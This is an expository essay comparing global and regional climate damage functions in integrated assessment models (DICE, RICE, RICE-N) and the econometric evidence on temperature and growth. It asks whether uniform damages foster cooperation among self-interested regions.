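# Regional and global climate damage functions in integrated assessment models, and whether uniform damages produce cooperation

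## Damage functions and what cooperation means in a climate-economy model

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations linking the economy and the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. Economists use these models to estimate the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide and to work out how fast emissions should fall. The US government and others have used them to put a money value on carbon when writing regulations. The damage function is the equation that converts a rise in temperature into a fraction of output lost. It is usually a single line, but Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, count estimating damages among the thorniest issues in climate economics.

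The best-known family of IAMs began with DICE, which William Nordhaus developed around 1990 and which models the world as one economy. RICE divides the world into regions. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, which puts a learning computer program in charge of each region. Modellers disagree about whether every region should face the same damage curve, and one claim about RICE-N is that this choice affects whether self-interested regions cooperate.

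### One turn of the cycle

Recent versions of these models run in five-year steps. Each step begins with gross output, which is what a region would produce if warming did it no harm and it spent nothing on cutting emissions. Gross output depends on the region's capital (its machines and buildings), its labour force and the productivity of both. Production causes emissions in proportion to the carbon intensity of the economy and the share of emissions that policy has not cut.

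Emissions from all regions then flow into one stock of carbon. Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, divide that stock among the atmosphere, the upper ocean with the biosphere, and the deep ocean, and let carbon pass slowly between them. Carbon in the atmosphere traps heat, by an amount that rises with the logarithm of its mass, and the global mean temperature follows with a lag because the deep ocean is slow to warm. Warming takes its share of output through the damage function, abatement (cutting emissions at a cost) takes another share, and the region keeps the rest:

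> net output = (1 − damage fraction) × (1 − abatement cost fraction) × gross output

The region consumes part of its net output and invests the rest in new capital, which raises gross output in the next step. Damage therefore reduces both the region's current consumption and its later capital stock.

Suppose an invented region has a gross output of $10 trillion in 2050, when the world is 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Barrage and Nordhaus make losses grow with the square of warming and reach 3.1% of output at 3 °C, so at 2 °C the damage fraction is 3.1% × (2/3)², or 1.4%. To calculate the cost of abatement, they raise the fraction of emissions cut to a power and multiply the result by the cost of eliminating all emissions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives that power as 2.6. On Barrage and Nordhaus's figures, eliminating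 all emissions would have cost 11% of output in 2020, and this cost falls by 1.7% a year, to about 6.6% in 2050. If the region cuts its emissions by half, it pays 6.6% × 0.5^2.6, or 1.1% of output. This is about a sixth of the cost of eliminating all emissions, because the cheapest cuts are made first.

Net output is then 0.986 × 0.989 × $10 trillion, or about $9.75 trillion. Damage reduces output by $138 billion and abatement by $107 billion. If the region saves a quarter of net output, it invests about $2.4 trillion and consumes $7.3 trillion. Suppose that without any policy it would emit a third of a kilogram of carbon dioxide per dollar of output, or 3.3 billion tonnes in total. Avoiding half of those emissions keeps the world about 0.0008 °C cooler, since warming is very roughly half a degree per trillion tonnes. The region pays the whole $107 billion for cooling that every region shares.

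### What "uniform" can mean

Three separate modelling choices can hide behind the word "uniform", and a model may be uniform in one respect and not in another.

Modellers have to choose which temperature to use in the damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus use the global mean, assuming it is an adequate proxy for the other changes that come with warming. In *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues (2021) instead use RICE50+, a descendant of DICE with 57 regions, and calculate losses from an estimate of each region's own temperature. The choice matters even if every region has the same damage curve. On the DICE curve, a region that warms by 3 °C while the world warms by 2 °C would lose 3.1% of its output if local temperature drives the loss, but 1.4% if the global mean does.

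A model can use a single global temperature and still have regional damages if its damage coefficients differ by region. Chen and Shi apply one global mean temperature to twelve regions but calibrate the damage curve separately for each. At 2 °C, Russia loses 0.46% of its output, the United States 0.56%, Africa 1.47% and India 1.55%. By contrast, the coefficients in the damage equation that Zhang and colleagues print for RICE-N have no regional index, so every region loses the same fraction of its output.

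Equal fractions are still not equal sums of money. At 1.4%, a $10 trillion economy loses $138 billion and a $1 trillion economy loses $14 billion. The reverse can happen too, as the regional calibration that van der Ploeg and Rezai (2018) use in *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* makes plain:

| Region | Damage coefficient (global average = 1) | GDP in 2015 | Yearly damage per tonne of carbon in the air |
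|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.61 | $2.0 trillion | $0.099 |
| United States | 0.30 | $18.0 trillion | $0.103 |
| Europe | 1.89 | $16.8 trillion | $0.603 |
| China | 0.15 | $10.8 trillion | $0.031 |

Africa's coefficient is almost nine times that of the United States, but the American economy is nine times larger, so the two lose nearly the same amount of money per tonne. The cost of avoiding a tonne does not depend much on a country's size, whereas the damage a tonne does to it grows with its economy. Under equal percentage losses, a large economy therefore has a much stronger reason of its own to abate than a small one.

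In the claim that uniform damages produce cooperation, "uniform" means that every region loses the same percentage of its output at a given global mean temperature. Damages are regional when these percentages differ because regions have different damage coefficients, different local temperatures, or both.

### Self-interest, cooperation and the price of a tonne

The *social cost of carbon* is the monetary value, discounted to the present, of the harm done worldwide by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies and $175 for one emitted in 2050.

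The *domestic cost of carbon* is the part of that harm that falls on one country. The domestic costs of all countries add up to the social cost. The difference can be large. *Policy Insights from the EMF 32 Study on U.S. Carbon Tax Scenarios* gives a global value of $48 a ton for 2025 and a domestic value for the United States of about $7.

In the *self-interested outcome*, or Nash equilibrium, each region follows the plan that is best for itself given what the others do. Gazzotti and colleagues compute it by repeatedly letting each region choose its plan, taking the others' behaviour as given and counting only its own climate losses, until the plans stop changing.

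*Full cooperation* means that regions choose the abatement that maximises the sum of their welfare, usually a weighted sum. Each region then treats the damage its emissions cause abroad as if it occurred at home.

*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' abatement while doing less oneself. A government can free-ride without bad faith, simply by comparing its own costs with its own benefits. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) blames free-riding for the failure of agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol, and finds that without penalties for outsiders, only coalitions that abate very little are stable.

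Suppose the world consists of twenty regions identical to the invented one, so that damages are uniform in both percentage and money terms. One more tonne costs each region about 7 cents a year. If governments discount the future at a rate two percentage points above economic growth, the present value of that damage is roughly $3.40 for each region and $69 for the world. (The full DICE figure for 2050 is higher, partly because warming in that model continues well past 2 °C.) Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of abating the last and hardest tonne in 2050 at $515, and earlier tonnes cost less. A region that stops abating when the next tonne costs more than $3.40 cuts its emissions by about 4%. If all twenty regions continue until the next tonne costs more than $69, each cuts its emissions by about 28%. Van der Ploeg and Rezai give the general rule that, among N identical countries, the carbon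 price each sets for itself is 1/N of the cooperative price.

This arithmetic deliberately leaves out negotiation, trade and any way for one region to reward or punish another. Any argument that uniform damages produce cooperation has to be based on a mechanism of that kind.

Modeling "full cooperation" also requires choosing how much weight to give each region's welfare. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, compares the two usual options in RICE. Negishi weights, the standard choice, are larger for richer regions. They cancel out the greater value of an extra dollar to a poor person, so the planner gains nothing by moving money from rich to poor. Utilitarian weights count everyone's welfare equally. With utilitarian weights, the best single carbon price is 15% higher than with Negishi weights, and if prices may differ between rich and poor regions, emissions fall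 21% below the Negishi result. Chen and Shi shift the weight between developed and developing regions across almost its whole range and find that warming in 2620 stays between 2.8 and 3.3 °C. In these models, the weights seem to affect the carbon price and who cuts emissions more than they affect long-run warming.

The gap between cooperation and self-interest is much wider than that. Chen and Shi find warming of about 3 °C in 2620 under joint maximisation and about 6 °C when each region acts in its own interest. For 2100, Gazzotti and colleagues report averages of 1.8 °C with cooperation and 3 °C without it. Van der Ploeg and Rezai find that warming peaks at 2.9 °C with a global deal and 4.0 °C without one, and they expect worse if the countries within each bloc also fail to cooperate. All three studies use different damages for different regions, so their results cannot show whether uniform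 damages would narrow the gap.

### Cooperation as an assumption and as a result

In most IAMs, the modeller imposes cooperation. Barrage and Nordhaus's optimal policy has every nation taking part from 2025 with the same carbon price, an assumption they describe as highly optimistic and keep as a benchmark for efficiency. *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* explains that RICE50+ solves for either a cooperative or a Nash equilibrium, depending on which option the user selects. A cooperative run estimates what the world would gain if regions acted together, but it cannot be evidence that they would, because one planner makes every decision.

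Zhang and colleagues set up RICE-N to see whether cooperation would emerge. They train the regions by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each region's reward is the welfare its own population gets from consumption, discounted over time, and does not include other regions' welfare. There is no world government, but regions may negotiate before they act. The organisers of a competition built on the model required entrants to keep the agents self-interested, so that any improvement in the global result would come from the negotiating rules.

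Even in RICE-N, some cooperation may come from the design. In the basic version, regions decide for themselves whether to sign an agreement, but they cannot break it afterwards. Once a region accepts, an action mask, a rule that removes choices from an agent, blocks every mitigation rate (the fraction of emissions cut) below the one the region promised. Zhang and colleagues regard agreements without such enforcement as more realistic.

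High mitigation rates are weak evidence of cooperation. In the self-interested runs of Gazzotti and colleagues, large countries with high expected losses and fairly cheap abatement (India above all, then China and the United States) cut their 2050 emissions by between 20% and 75%. Agents that learn by trial and error may also stop short of their best strategy, so an agent may abate only because it has not yet discovered how to free-ride. To establish emergent cooperation, a modeller needs to show that each region's trained agent abates more than the region would in the self-interested outcome of the same model, and that it could not profit by abating less.

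Two questions are in dispute. The empirical question is whether a single function of global mean temperature describes how warming harms economies, or whether losses follow local temperature and differ from region to region. The behavioural question is whether regions that each pursue their own reward abate beyond the self-interested level when all stand to lose the same fraction of output and, if they do so in a simulation, whether the uniform damage function is the reason.

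## The case for one damage curve driven by global mean temperature

William Nordhaus (1941–2026) shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics for bringing climate change into models of long-run growth. In DICE he wrote the damage from warming as one equation for the whole world. In its current form it is:

> damage fraction = ψ × T²

T is the rise in global mean temperature since 1765, and ψ is a single number. Defenders of this approach accept that some countries suffer more than others. But they argue that one curve is accurate enough to estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the world and how fast the world should cut emissions, and that the evidence hardly supports anything more detailed.

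### Why one curve might be enough

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Lagos warms the world as much as a tonne emitted in Oslo. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* that cumulative emissions determine maximum warming for decades after emissions have fallen to zero. A modeller can therefore calculate the global mean temperature from the world total without knowing who emitted what.

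People live with local temperatures, but these move roughly in step with the global mean. A place that warms one and a half times as fast as the world tends to keep that ratio as warming continues. If it does, the regional details fold into ψ. Suppose region i produces a share wᵢ of world output, warms by kᵢ degrees for each degree of global warming, and loses aᵢ times the square of its own warming. The world then loses

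> Σ wᵢ × aᵢ × (kᵢ × T)² = (Σ wᵢ × aᵢ × kᵢ²) × T²

The bracket on the right does not contain T, so it is a single number, ψ. One curve can therefore reproduce the world total exactly, even if every region differs, as long as the output shares, coefficients and warming ratios stay fixed. DICE keeps ψ constant, but it ought to rise if hot countries come to produce a larger share of world output, unless growing richer also makes them less vulnerable.

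There is little evidence even for the world total. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) collects 61 estimates from 33 studies, only 18 of which break the loss down by region or country. To compare national losses at the same level of warming, Tol adjusts them using the global curve, which he has found more robust than fitting a curve to each country. A modeller who wants dozens of regional coefficients has to find them elsewhere, usually in statistical studies of countries' weather and growth.

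A small model is also easy to check. Anyone can change ψ and rerun DICE. In their 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus report that eleven scenarios covering 500 years take 12 seconds on a fast PC. They argue that economists need a model this manageable to study many uncertainties at once. Other researchers still build on DICE for that reason. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE-2023 and ran 2,000 simulations with different parameter values.

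### How Barrage and Nordhaus built the DICE-2023 curve

Using global mean temperature as a proxy for every harmful change leaves out the speed of warming and captures slow effects such as sea-level rise only indirectly. Barrage and Nordhaus accept these limitations and model losses as growing in proportion to output and with the square of warming.

That leaves the height of the curve, which they fix at 3 °C by adding up three amounts. A synthesis of published studies gives a loss of 1.62% of output, up from 1.22% in the previous version. A study of tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly) adds 1%. The last 0.5% is their own judgement, an allowance for uncertainty and for effects that the studies omit. The total is 3.12%, and dividing by the square of 3 gives the coefficient:

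> ψ = 0.0312 ÷ 9 = 0.003467

At 2 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 4, or 1.39% of output. At 4.5 °C it is 0.003467 × 20.25, or 7.02%.

The unrounded components come from the draft. In the published paper, Barrage and Nordhaus round them to 1.6%, 1% and 0.5%, and give totals of 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Their scenarios also agree with the formula, with a loss of 1.4% in 2100 when warming is held to 2 °C. But they describe the new coefficient, 0.003467, as almost twice the one in DICE-2016, when it is only about one and a half times as large. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, list coefficients of 0.00236 and 0.00227 for the versions that Nordhaus published in 2017 and 2018.

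Only about half of the 3.12% comes from the synthesis of damage studies. Nearly a third depends on one study of tipping points, and a sixth is an allowance based on judgement. That allowance may be low. When Tol filled the gaps in eight studies with averages from studies that did cover the missing sectors, the estimated loss rose by 63% on average. Raising the synthesis's 1.62% by the same proportion would add about 1% of output, twice the allowance in DICE, although some of that might overlap with the tipping points.

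### How far the aggregate curves differ

Other economists estimate different damage curves. In a 2024 update of his meta-analysis, Tol fitted seven functions to the estimates. Ye and colleagues report that the best was 0.45T + 0.082T² per cent, which steepens much less with warming than the DICE curve. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner find far larger losses. Barrage and Nordhaus run DICE with an alternative curve that puts losses at 9% at 3 °C, which they consider a reasonable middle ground among Howard and Sterner's preferred estimates.

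According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, Martin Weitzman argued in 2012 that catastrophic thresholds require a steeper damage function. He took a quadratic much like Nordhaus's and added a term that raises temperature to the power 6.754. The added term is negligible at 2 °C, but at 6 °C it brings total losses to half of output.

| Curve | Loss at 2 °C | 3 °C | 4.5 °C | 6 °C |
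|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tol, best fit | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| DICE-2023 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Howard and Sterner, as adapted for DICE | 4% | 9% | 20% | 36% |
| Weitzman | 1.0% | 2.9% | 15% | 50% |

Howard and Sterner disagree with Nordhaus about the level of the damage curve, and theirs is about three times as high throughout. Weitzman's curve nearly matches DICE-2023 up to 3 °C and diverges only at higher temperatures, where there are few data to show which is right.

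Both sides in the dispute over the level of damages used meta-analysis, which is awkward for the profession because Howard (2026) describes it as the accepted objective way to combine estimates. Part of the gap comes from deciding which estimates to include. Tol writes that Howard and Sterner appear to have misread some papers and counted some estimates twice, and Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about Howard and Sterner's sample and procedures. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) recounts that Nordhaus's 2019 Nobel Prize paper used both Howard and Sterner's curve and one he had estimated with a co-author, to show how uncertain the damages are. Howard notes that the disparities remain after newer work by Tol and by Barrage and Nordhaus. The US Environmental Protection Agency used Howard and Sterner's work in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon.

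Another part of the gap, probably a larger one, depends on whether studies treat warming as reducing each year's output or as permanently slowing growth. Tol compares the two approaches on a path that reaches 4.3 °C in 2100. Studies that model a reduction in each year's output imply market losses of about 1.8% of output, while those that tie the growth rate to the level of temperature imply 36%. Tol rejects the larger figure because in standard growth theory the effect of such a shock fades, and he criticizes Howard and Sterner for pooling both kinds of estimate.

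van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta (2023), in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, start instead from models of physical impacts. Their medium estimates are 10% to 12% of GDP in 2100 if the world warms by 3 °C, and about 2% if warming stays well below 2 °C. A quadratic that passes through 11% at 3 °C does not fall to 2% until about 1.3 °C, so their results seem to imply a curve steeper than a quadratic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has declined to pick a winner. In a passage that a Royal Society conference report quotes, it concluded that the estimates are too far apart, and the methods too hard to compare, to identify a robust range.

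### Is the curve too flat at high warming?

Keen and colleagues think economists badly underestimate the harm of high warming. They point out that at 5.5 °C of warming, New York would have 55 days a year of potentially deadly heat and humidity. The DICE-2023 formula gives a loss of 10.5% of output for the same warming.

They also attack the scientific basis for a smooth curve. Nordhaus defended the quadratic by citing a 2008 survey by Timothy Lenton and others, which he read as finding no critical tipping point within 300 years unless warming reached 3 °C. The survey warned that several tipping points could be reached this century. Its 300-year figure was the minimum time the Greenland ice sheet would take to melt after passing its tipping point. Lenton co-wrote both the survey and the critique, so Nordhaus's reading is hard to defend.

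Damage estimates depend heavily on the probabilities that a modeller gives to such events. In earlier work, Nordhaus assumed that a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation would cost 25% of world output and gave it a 0.6% chance at 3 °C of warming. With strong risk aversion, avoiding even that chance was worth 1% of output, about half of his total damages.

Keen and colleagues' most basic complaint is that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damages. The model's growth assumptions partly explain this. In the base run of the 2023 draft, world output rises from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100. Even if damage halved output in 2100, it would still be more than three times its 2015 level, because productivity keeps growing whatever the temperature. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*,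 argue more generally that IAMs rest on flawed foundations, whose flaws matter most when the risks are immense.

Defenders point out that Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their equation for warming of 1 to 4 °C, warn readers of this limit, and stay within that range for the first hundred years of their scenarios. The new version includes tipping points. Tol adds that there are ten times as many estimates for warming beyond 3.2 °C as in his previous meta-analysis, which leaves less room for speculation. Users can also put a higher curve into the model. With the 9% curve, Barrage and Nordhaus get a social cost of carbon of $124 for 2020, compared with $50 in their standard optimal run, and the 2 °C target then passes a cost-benefit test.

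These answers are good if governments act, because warming in the optimal run is 2.6 °C in 2100, well inside the range the curve covers. They are weaker for the social cost of carbon under current policies, which includes damage far into the future, since warming in the draft's base run reaches 5.4 °C by 2150. A larger ψ also raises the whole curve without giving it a threshold. It is also unclear whether 1% is enough for tipping points. That component raises damages in DICE by about half, whereas Keen and colleagues cite work in which tipping points raise the model's social cost of carbon more than eightfold.

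Uncertainty about the curve also matters because emitting too much tends to be more costly than emitting too little. Rennels and colleagues assembled 100 models from published components, found the best policy for each, and calculated the loss from following that policy if a different model were right. Emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much was on average about four times as costly as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as costly in the worst cases. Much of the difference came from damage functions in which warming slows growth permanently. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss ends net emissions by 2050, well before the best policy for their approximation of DICE-2023 does. An economist could therefore accept Nordhaus's curve as the best single guess and still think that a policy based on it alone would be too lax.

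### What an average hides

A world average in dollars is a poor guide to most people's losses. At 2.5 °C, Tol puts the average loss at 1.7%, but most countries lose more than that, because a few rich countries produce much of the world's output. Across the studies with regional results, a country with a tenth of another's income per person loses about 4 percentage points more of its GDP if the two are equally hot. DICE cannot account for this difference because it calculates welfare from the world's average consumption per person, as if everyone shared the loss equally.

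Defenders of a single damage curve argue that setting a global carbon price requires only total damages. Each tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so its damages across all regions can be summed into one social cost of carbon, and governments can compensate the losers separately. Nordhaus also developed the RICE model for regional questions. Barrage and Nordhaus add that greater detail is often less valuable for deciding how to trade present against future consumption.

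This is a sound defence of the total, and the algebra for ψ supports it. It is less reassuring if nobody pays the compensation. It also does not help predict what governments will do, since a self-interested government compares the cost of abatement with losses inside its own borders.

### One decision-maker has nobody to free-ride on

In DICE, a single planner chooses how much the world saves and how far it cuts emissions. Since the model contains only one country, the domestic cost of carbon equals the social cost of carbon, and there is no gap between self-interest and cooperation to measure.

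Barrage and Nordhaus concede that some countries are unlikely to join the worldwide policies in their scenarios, and in the draft they list international cooperation among the questions that need a more detailed model.

Barrage and Nordhaus's optimal policy is worth about $120 trillion more than current policy in present value. Their base run represents current policy with an average world carbon price of $6 a tonne that rises by 2.5% a year. That price results from some mixture of self-interest, inertia and past agreements, so the $120 trillion does not measure the gain from cooperation over self-interest. To find out what self-interested regions would do, a modeller has to replace the planner with several decision-makers.

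A model can let regions set their own policies without changing the damage curve. In RICE-N, Zhang and colleagues gave every region the same percentage loss but let each one choose its own policy. DICE guarantees cooperation because it has a single decision-maker, not because it has a single damage curve.

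## The case for regional damages driven by local temperature

Some economists favour regional damages because people and crops are exposed to local temperatures rather than the global mean, and because a government deciding how much to abate wants to know what warming will do to its own country. They first replaced the single damage curve with separate damage coefficients for each region, but kept the global mean temperature as the input. Later they used each region's own temperature instead and estimated losses from records of how economies fared in hot and cool years.

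### Regional coefficients, one global temperature

RICE took the first step. *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* dates the model to 1996. Lang uses the 2010 version, which has twelve regions, each with its own functions for abatement costs and for damage from warming and sea-level rise. Estrada, Tol and Botzen (2023), in *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change*, list the temperature coefficients, which fit this equation:

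> loss in region i (% of output) = γᵢ × T + αᵢ × T²

T is still the global mean temperature. For the United States, γ is zero and α is 0.1414, so the loss at 2 °C is 0.1414 × 4, or 0.57%. For India, γ is 0.4385 and α is 0.1689, so the loss is 0.4385 × 2 + 0.1689 × 4, or 1.55%.

Chen and Shi calibrate a damage function that depends on temperature alone. They explain that damages in RICE also depend on sea-level rise and the mass of carbon in the air, but that the model's documentation does not state the function explicitly. Their losses at 2 °C agree with the coefficients in Estrada and colleagues to within rounding. The last column extends those coefficients to 4 °C.

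| Region | γ | α | Loss at 2 °C (Chen and Shi) | Loss at 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0 | 0.1151 | 0.46% | 1.8% |
| Rest of Eurasia | 0 | 0.1305 | 0.52% | 2.1% |
| United States | 0 | 0.1414 | 0.56% | 2.3% |
| Other high-income | 0 | 0.1564 | 0.62% | 2.5% |
| European Union | 0 | 0.1591 | 0.64% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 0 | 0.1617 | 0.65% | 2.6% |
| China | 0.0785 | 0.1259 | 0.66% | 2.3% |
| Latin America | 0.0609 | 0.1345 | 0.66% | 2.4% |
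| Other Asia | 0.1755 | 0.1734 | 1.04% | 3.5% |
| Middle East | 0.278 | 0.1586 | 1.19% | 3.6% |
| Africa | 0.341 | 0.1983 | 1.47% | 4.5% |
| India | 0.4385 | 0.1689 | 1.55% | 4.5% |

The linear term makes the first degree of warming costly for poor, hot regions. India loses more than four times as large a share of output as the United States at 1 °C, but only about twice as large a share at 4 °C. No region, not even Russia, gains from warming.

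These differences affect how much each region stands to lose from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Estrada and colleagues use the coefficients to divide the social cost of carbon among the regions. In an intermediate emissions scenario, with future harm discounted at 4% a year, the global total is $30 a tonne. India bears 17% of that, China 16%, Africa 15%, the United States 9% and Russia less than 2%.

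The coefficients are less certain. Europe's damage coefficient is more than twelve times China's in the calibration that van der Ploeg and Rezai use, whereas the two regions lose almost the same share of output in Chen and Shi's. A modeller who gives each region its own curve needs a dozen curves, and two published sets can disagree badly about which regions are vulnerable.

### From global warming to local warming

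Regions warm at different rates. Land warms faster than the ocean, mainly because it is drier. Much of the extra energy over the ocean goes into evaporating water, but soil often has too little moisture for that and heats up instead. The ocean also mixes some of its heat downwards.

High northern latitudes warm fastest. Melting snow and sea ice expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. In the tropics, storms carry much of the added heat high into the atmosphere, where it escapes to space more easily. Cold polar air mixes little, so warming near the poles stays close to the surface. Winds and ocean currents also carry heat towards the poles, a process that *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019) includes in a regional climate-economy model.

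Most modellers use a shortcut called pattern scaling:

> local warming = local factor × global warming

The factor for a place is the slope of a straight line relating temperature there to the global mean, fitted to the output of a large climate model. According to Estrada and colleagues, researchers have tested this method extensively, and it approximates the large models well, especially for average temperatures.

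Uneven warming raises total damage if damage grows with the square of temperature. Suppose one of two equal regions warms by 1 °C and the other by 3 °C. The average warming is 2 °C, and its square is 4, but the squares of the regional figures are 1 and 9, which average 5. A damage curve that uses the average warming therefore understates the loss by a fifth. Estrada and colleagues make this correction for the whole globe. In a scenario with very high emissions, their estimate of end-of-century losses rises from 7.7% of world output to 9.1%, and to 9.7% when they add variation between months and years.

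They conclude that the global mean is an inadequate summary of warming. That seems too strong for the world total, since the single coefficient ψ in DICE can be adjusted to include the correction for uneven warming as long as the local factors stay fixed. If the studies behind the damage curve already accounted for uneven warming, as regional studies often do, correcting for it again would count it twice. Local temperature matters more for estimating which regions lose.

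### Comparing a country with itself

Pattern scaling gives each region's temperature but not the harm it causes. Comparing hot and cold countries does not isolate that harm, because countries such as Mali and Norway differ in far more than temperature. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, report that income per person across countries is about 8.5% lower for each extra degree of average temperature, but many economists think that institutions and history explain most of this gap.

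Dell and colleagues therefore compare each country with itself. Suppose a poor country averages 25 °C and normally grows by 4% a year. One year is half a degree hotter there, but not elsewhere, and growth drops to 3%. In the same year, an oil shock lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points in every country. The remaining 0.7 points are attributed to the heat, which is 1.4 points per degree. Economists use a panel regression to make this comparison for all countries and years at once.

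The subtraction relies on two sets of constants. A *country fixed effect* is a constant for each country that removes whatever does not change there, such as its geography, colonial past and usual climate. A *year fixed effect* is a constant for each year that removes whatever affects all countries alike. Critics object that this includes any harm a warmer world does to everyone at once.

A hot year can do two kinds of damage. It may ruin a harvest, in which case output recovers when the weather does. Economists call this a *level effect*. Or it may cause a firm to put off an investment, or bring down a government, and leave the country permanently behind. That is a *growth effect*. Dell and colleagues combine the two in one equation:

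> growth this year = usual growth + (β + γ) × temperature this year − β × temperature last year

Here β is the level effect and γ is the growth effect (not the γ used in RICE). Suppose one hot year reduces output by 1%. If this is purely a level effect, growth is one percentage point lower that year and one point higher the next, and output returns to its old path. If it is purely a growth effect, growth returns to its normal rate the next year without rising above it, so output stays 1% below its old path.

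If the higher temperature is permanent, a level effect still lowers output by 1% after fifty years, but a growth effect of one percentage point a year lowers it by 39%. To tell the two apart, economists include the temperatures of earlier years in the regression and add up the coefficients, which sum to zero for a pure level effect.

### What the regressions found

Dell and colleagues used data on 125 countries from 1950 to 2003. In poor countries (those with below-median income), a year that was 1 °C hotter reduced growth by about 1.3 percentage points. In rich countries they found no robust effect. Hot years reduced industrial as well as agricultural output in poor countries and made irregular changes of national leader more likely.

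There was little sign of a rebound. When the regression included ten earlier years of temperature, the coefficients for poor countries still added up to −1.2 points. But this sum was only weakly significant, and adding rainfall shrank it to −0.9 and made it insignificant. Dell and colleagues call their evidence for growth effects suggestive, which seems fair.

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, fitted a curve rather than a straight line to data from 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They expected a curve because crops and workers do well up to a threshold somewhere between 20 and 30 °C, after which their output drops steeply. Averaging over a whole country and year smooths this abrupt change into a hump-shaped curve.

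Suppose, as a made-up example, that each extra degree raises output by 0.5% in hours below the threshold and lowers it by 2% in hours above. If 10% of a country's working hours are above the threshold, an extra degree changes its output by 0.9 × 0.5% − 0.1 × 2%, a gain of 0.25%. If 40% are above, it loses 0.5%. The two effects balance at 20%. The average temperature that maximizes a country's output is therefore well below the temperature at which its crops and workers start to suffer.

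Burke and colleagues put that best temperature at about 13 °C. Their curve may also explain why Dell and colleagues found no effect in rich countries. Rich countries lie on both sides of the peak, so a straight line fitted to them is nearly flat.

The two teams disagree about why poor countries suffer more. When Dell and colleagues allowed for separate effects of being poor and being hot, the harm was associated with poverty. Burke and colleagues found that rich and poor countries respond alike at the same temperature, and that poor countries suffer more because they are hot. Few countries are both hot and rich, so the data can hardly separate the two explanations, and Burke and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for such countries are much less certain. The cause matters for forecasts because economic growth will protect people if the cause is poverty, whereas each further degree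 will do more harm than the last if the cause is heat. Under either explanation, regions lose different shares of output.

Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020), in *The impact of climate conditions on economic production*, used data from 1,545 states and provinces in 77 countries, though many hot and poor countries are missing. They separated the effect of a change in temperature, which shifts the level of output, from the effect of the temperature itself, which could alter growth for as long as it lasts. They found robust evidence that temperature changes affect output, but no evidence of a permanent effect on growth. In a region that averages 25 °C, a rise of 1 °C reduced output by roughly 3%.

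This supports Tol's objection to damage estimates that let warming slow growth forever. Kalkuhl and Wenz also point out that regressions like that of Burke and colleagues oddly imply that a given amount of warming does more damage the longer it takes to occur, and that the damage builds up exponentially.

### Why some regions might gain

Burke and colleagues' main estimate for the effect of temperature on yearly growth is:

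> effect on growth = 0.0127 × T − 0.0005 × T²

T is now the country's own average temperature, not the amount of global warming. Raising a cold country from 5 to 6 °C changes growth by

> 0.0127 − 0.0005 × (36 − 25) = +0.0072

or about 0.7 percentage points more a year. Raising a hot country from 25 to 26 °C gives

> 0.0127 − 0.0005 × (676 − 625) = −0.0128

or about 1.3 points less. (The second coefficient is rounded. The exact optimum, 13.06 °C, implies a slightly smaller one, and a loss nearer 1.2 points.)

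Kalkuhl and Wenz's preferred regression also has heat hurting hot places most, but the effect happens once. They made a second estimate, too, by comparing the long-run output of warmer and cooler regions within the same country. Here are the three side by side, for a permanent rise of 1 °C:

| Estimate | Place averaging 5 °C | Place averaging 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | +0.7 points of growth a year | −1.2 to −1.3 points of growth a year |
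| Kalkuhl and Wenz, yearly changes | +0.1% of output, once | −3.5% of output, once |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz, long-run comparison | −2.3% of output, once | −2.3% of output, once |

If the growth effects are permanent, the hot country's loss in the first row exceeds its loss in the second within about three years. After fifty years, the cold country would be about 40% richer than without the extra degree, and the hot country about 45% poorer. These are large effects to attribute to 1 °C, and Burke and colleagues say their results are somewhat ambiguous about whether the losses are permanent.

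They nevertheless project the curve forward to 2100 under very high emissions. Compared with a world without climate change, 77% of countries are poorer per person and world output is 23% lower. Average income in the poorest 40% of countries is 75% lower, while the richest fifth gain slightly and Europe may benefit. The statistical uncertainty is so large that the middle 90% of their estimates for world output run from a loss of 58% to a gain of 66%.

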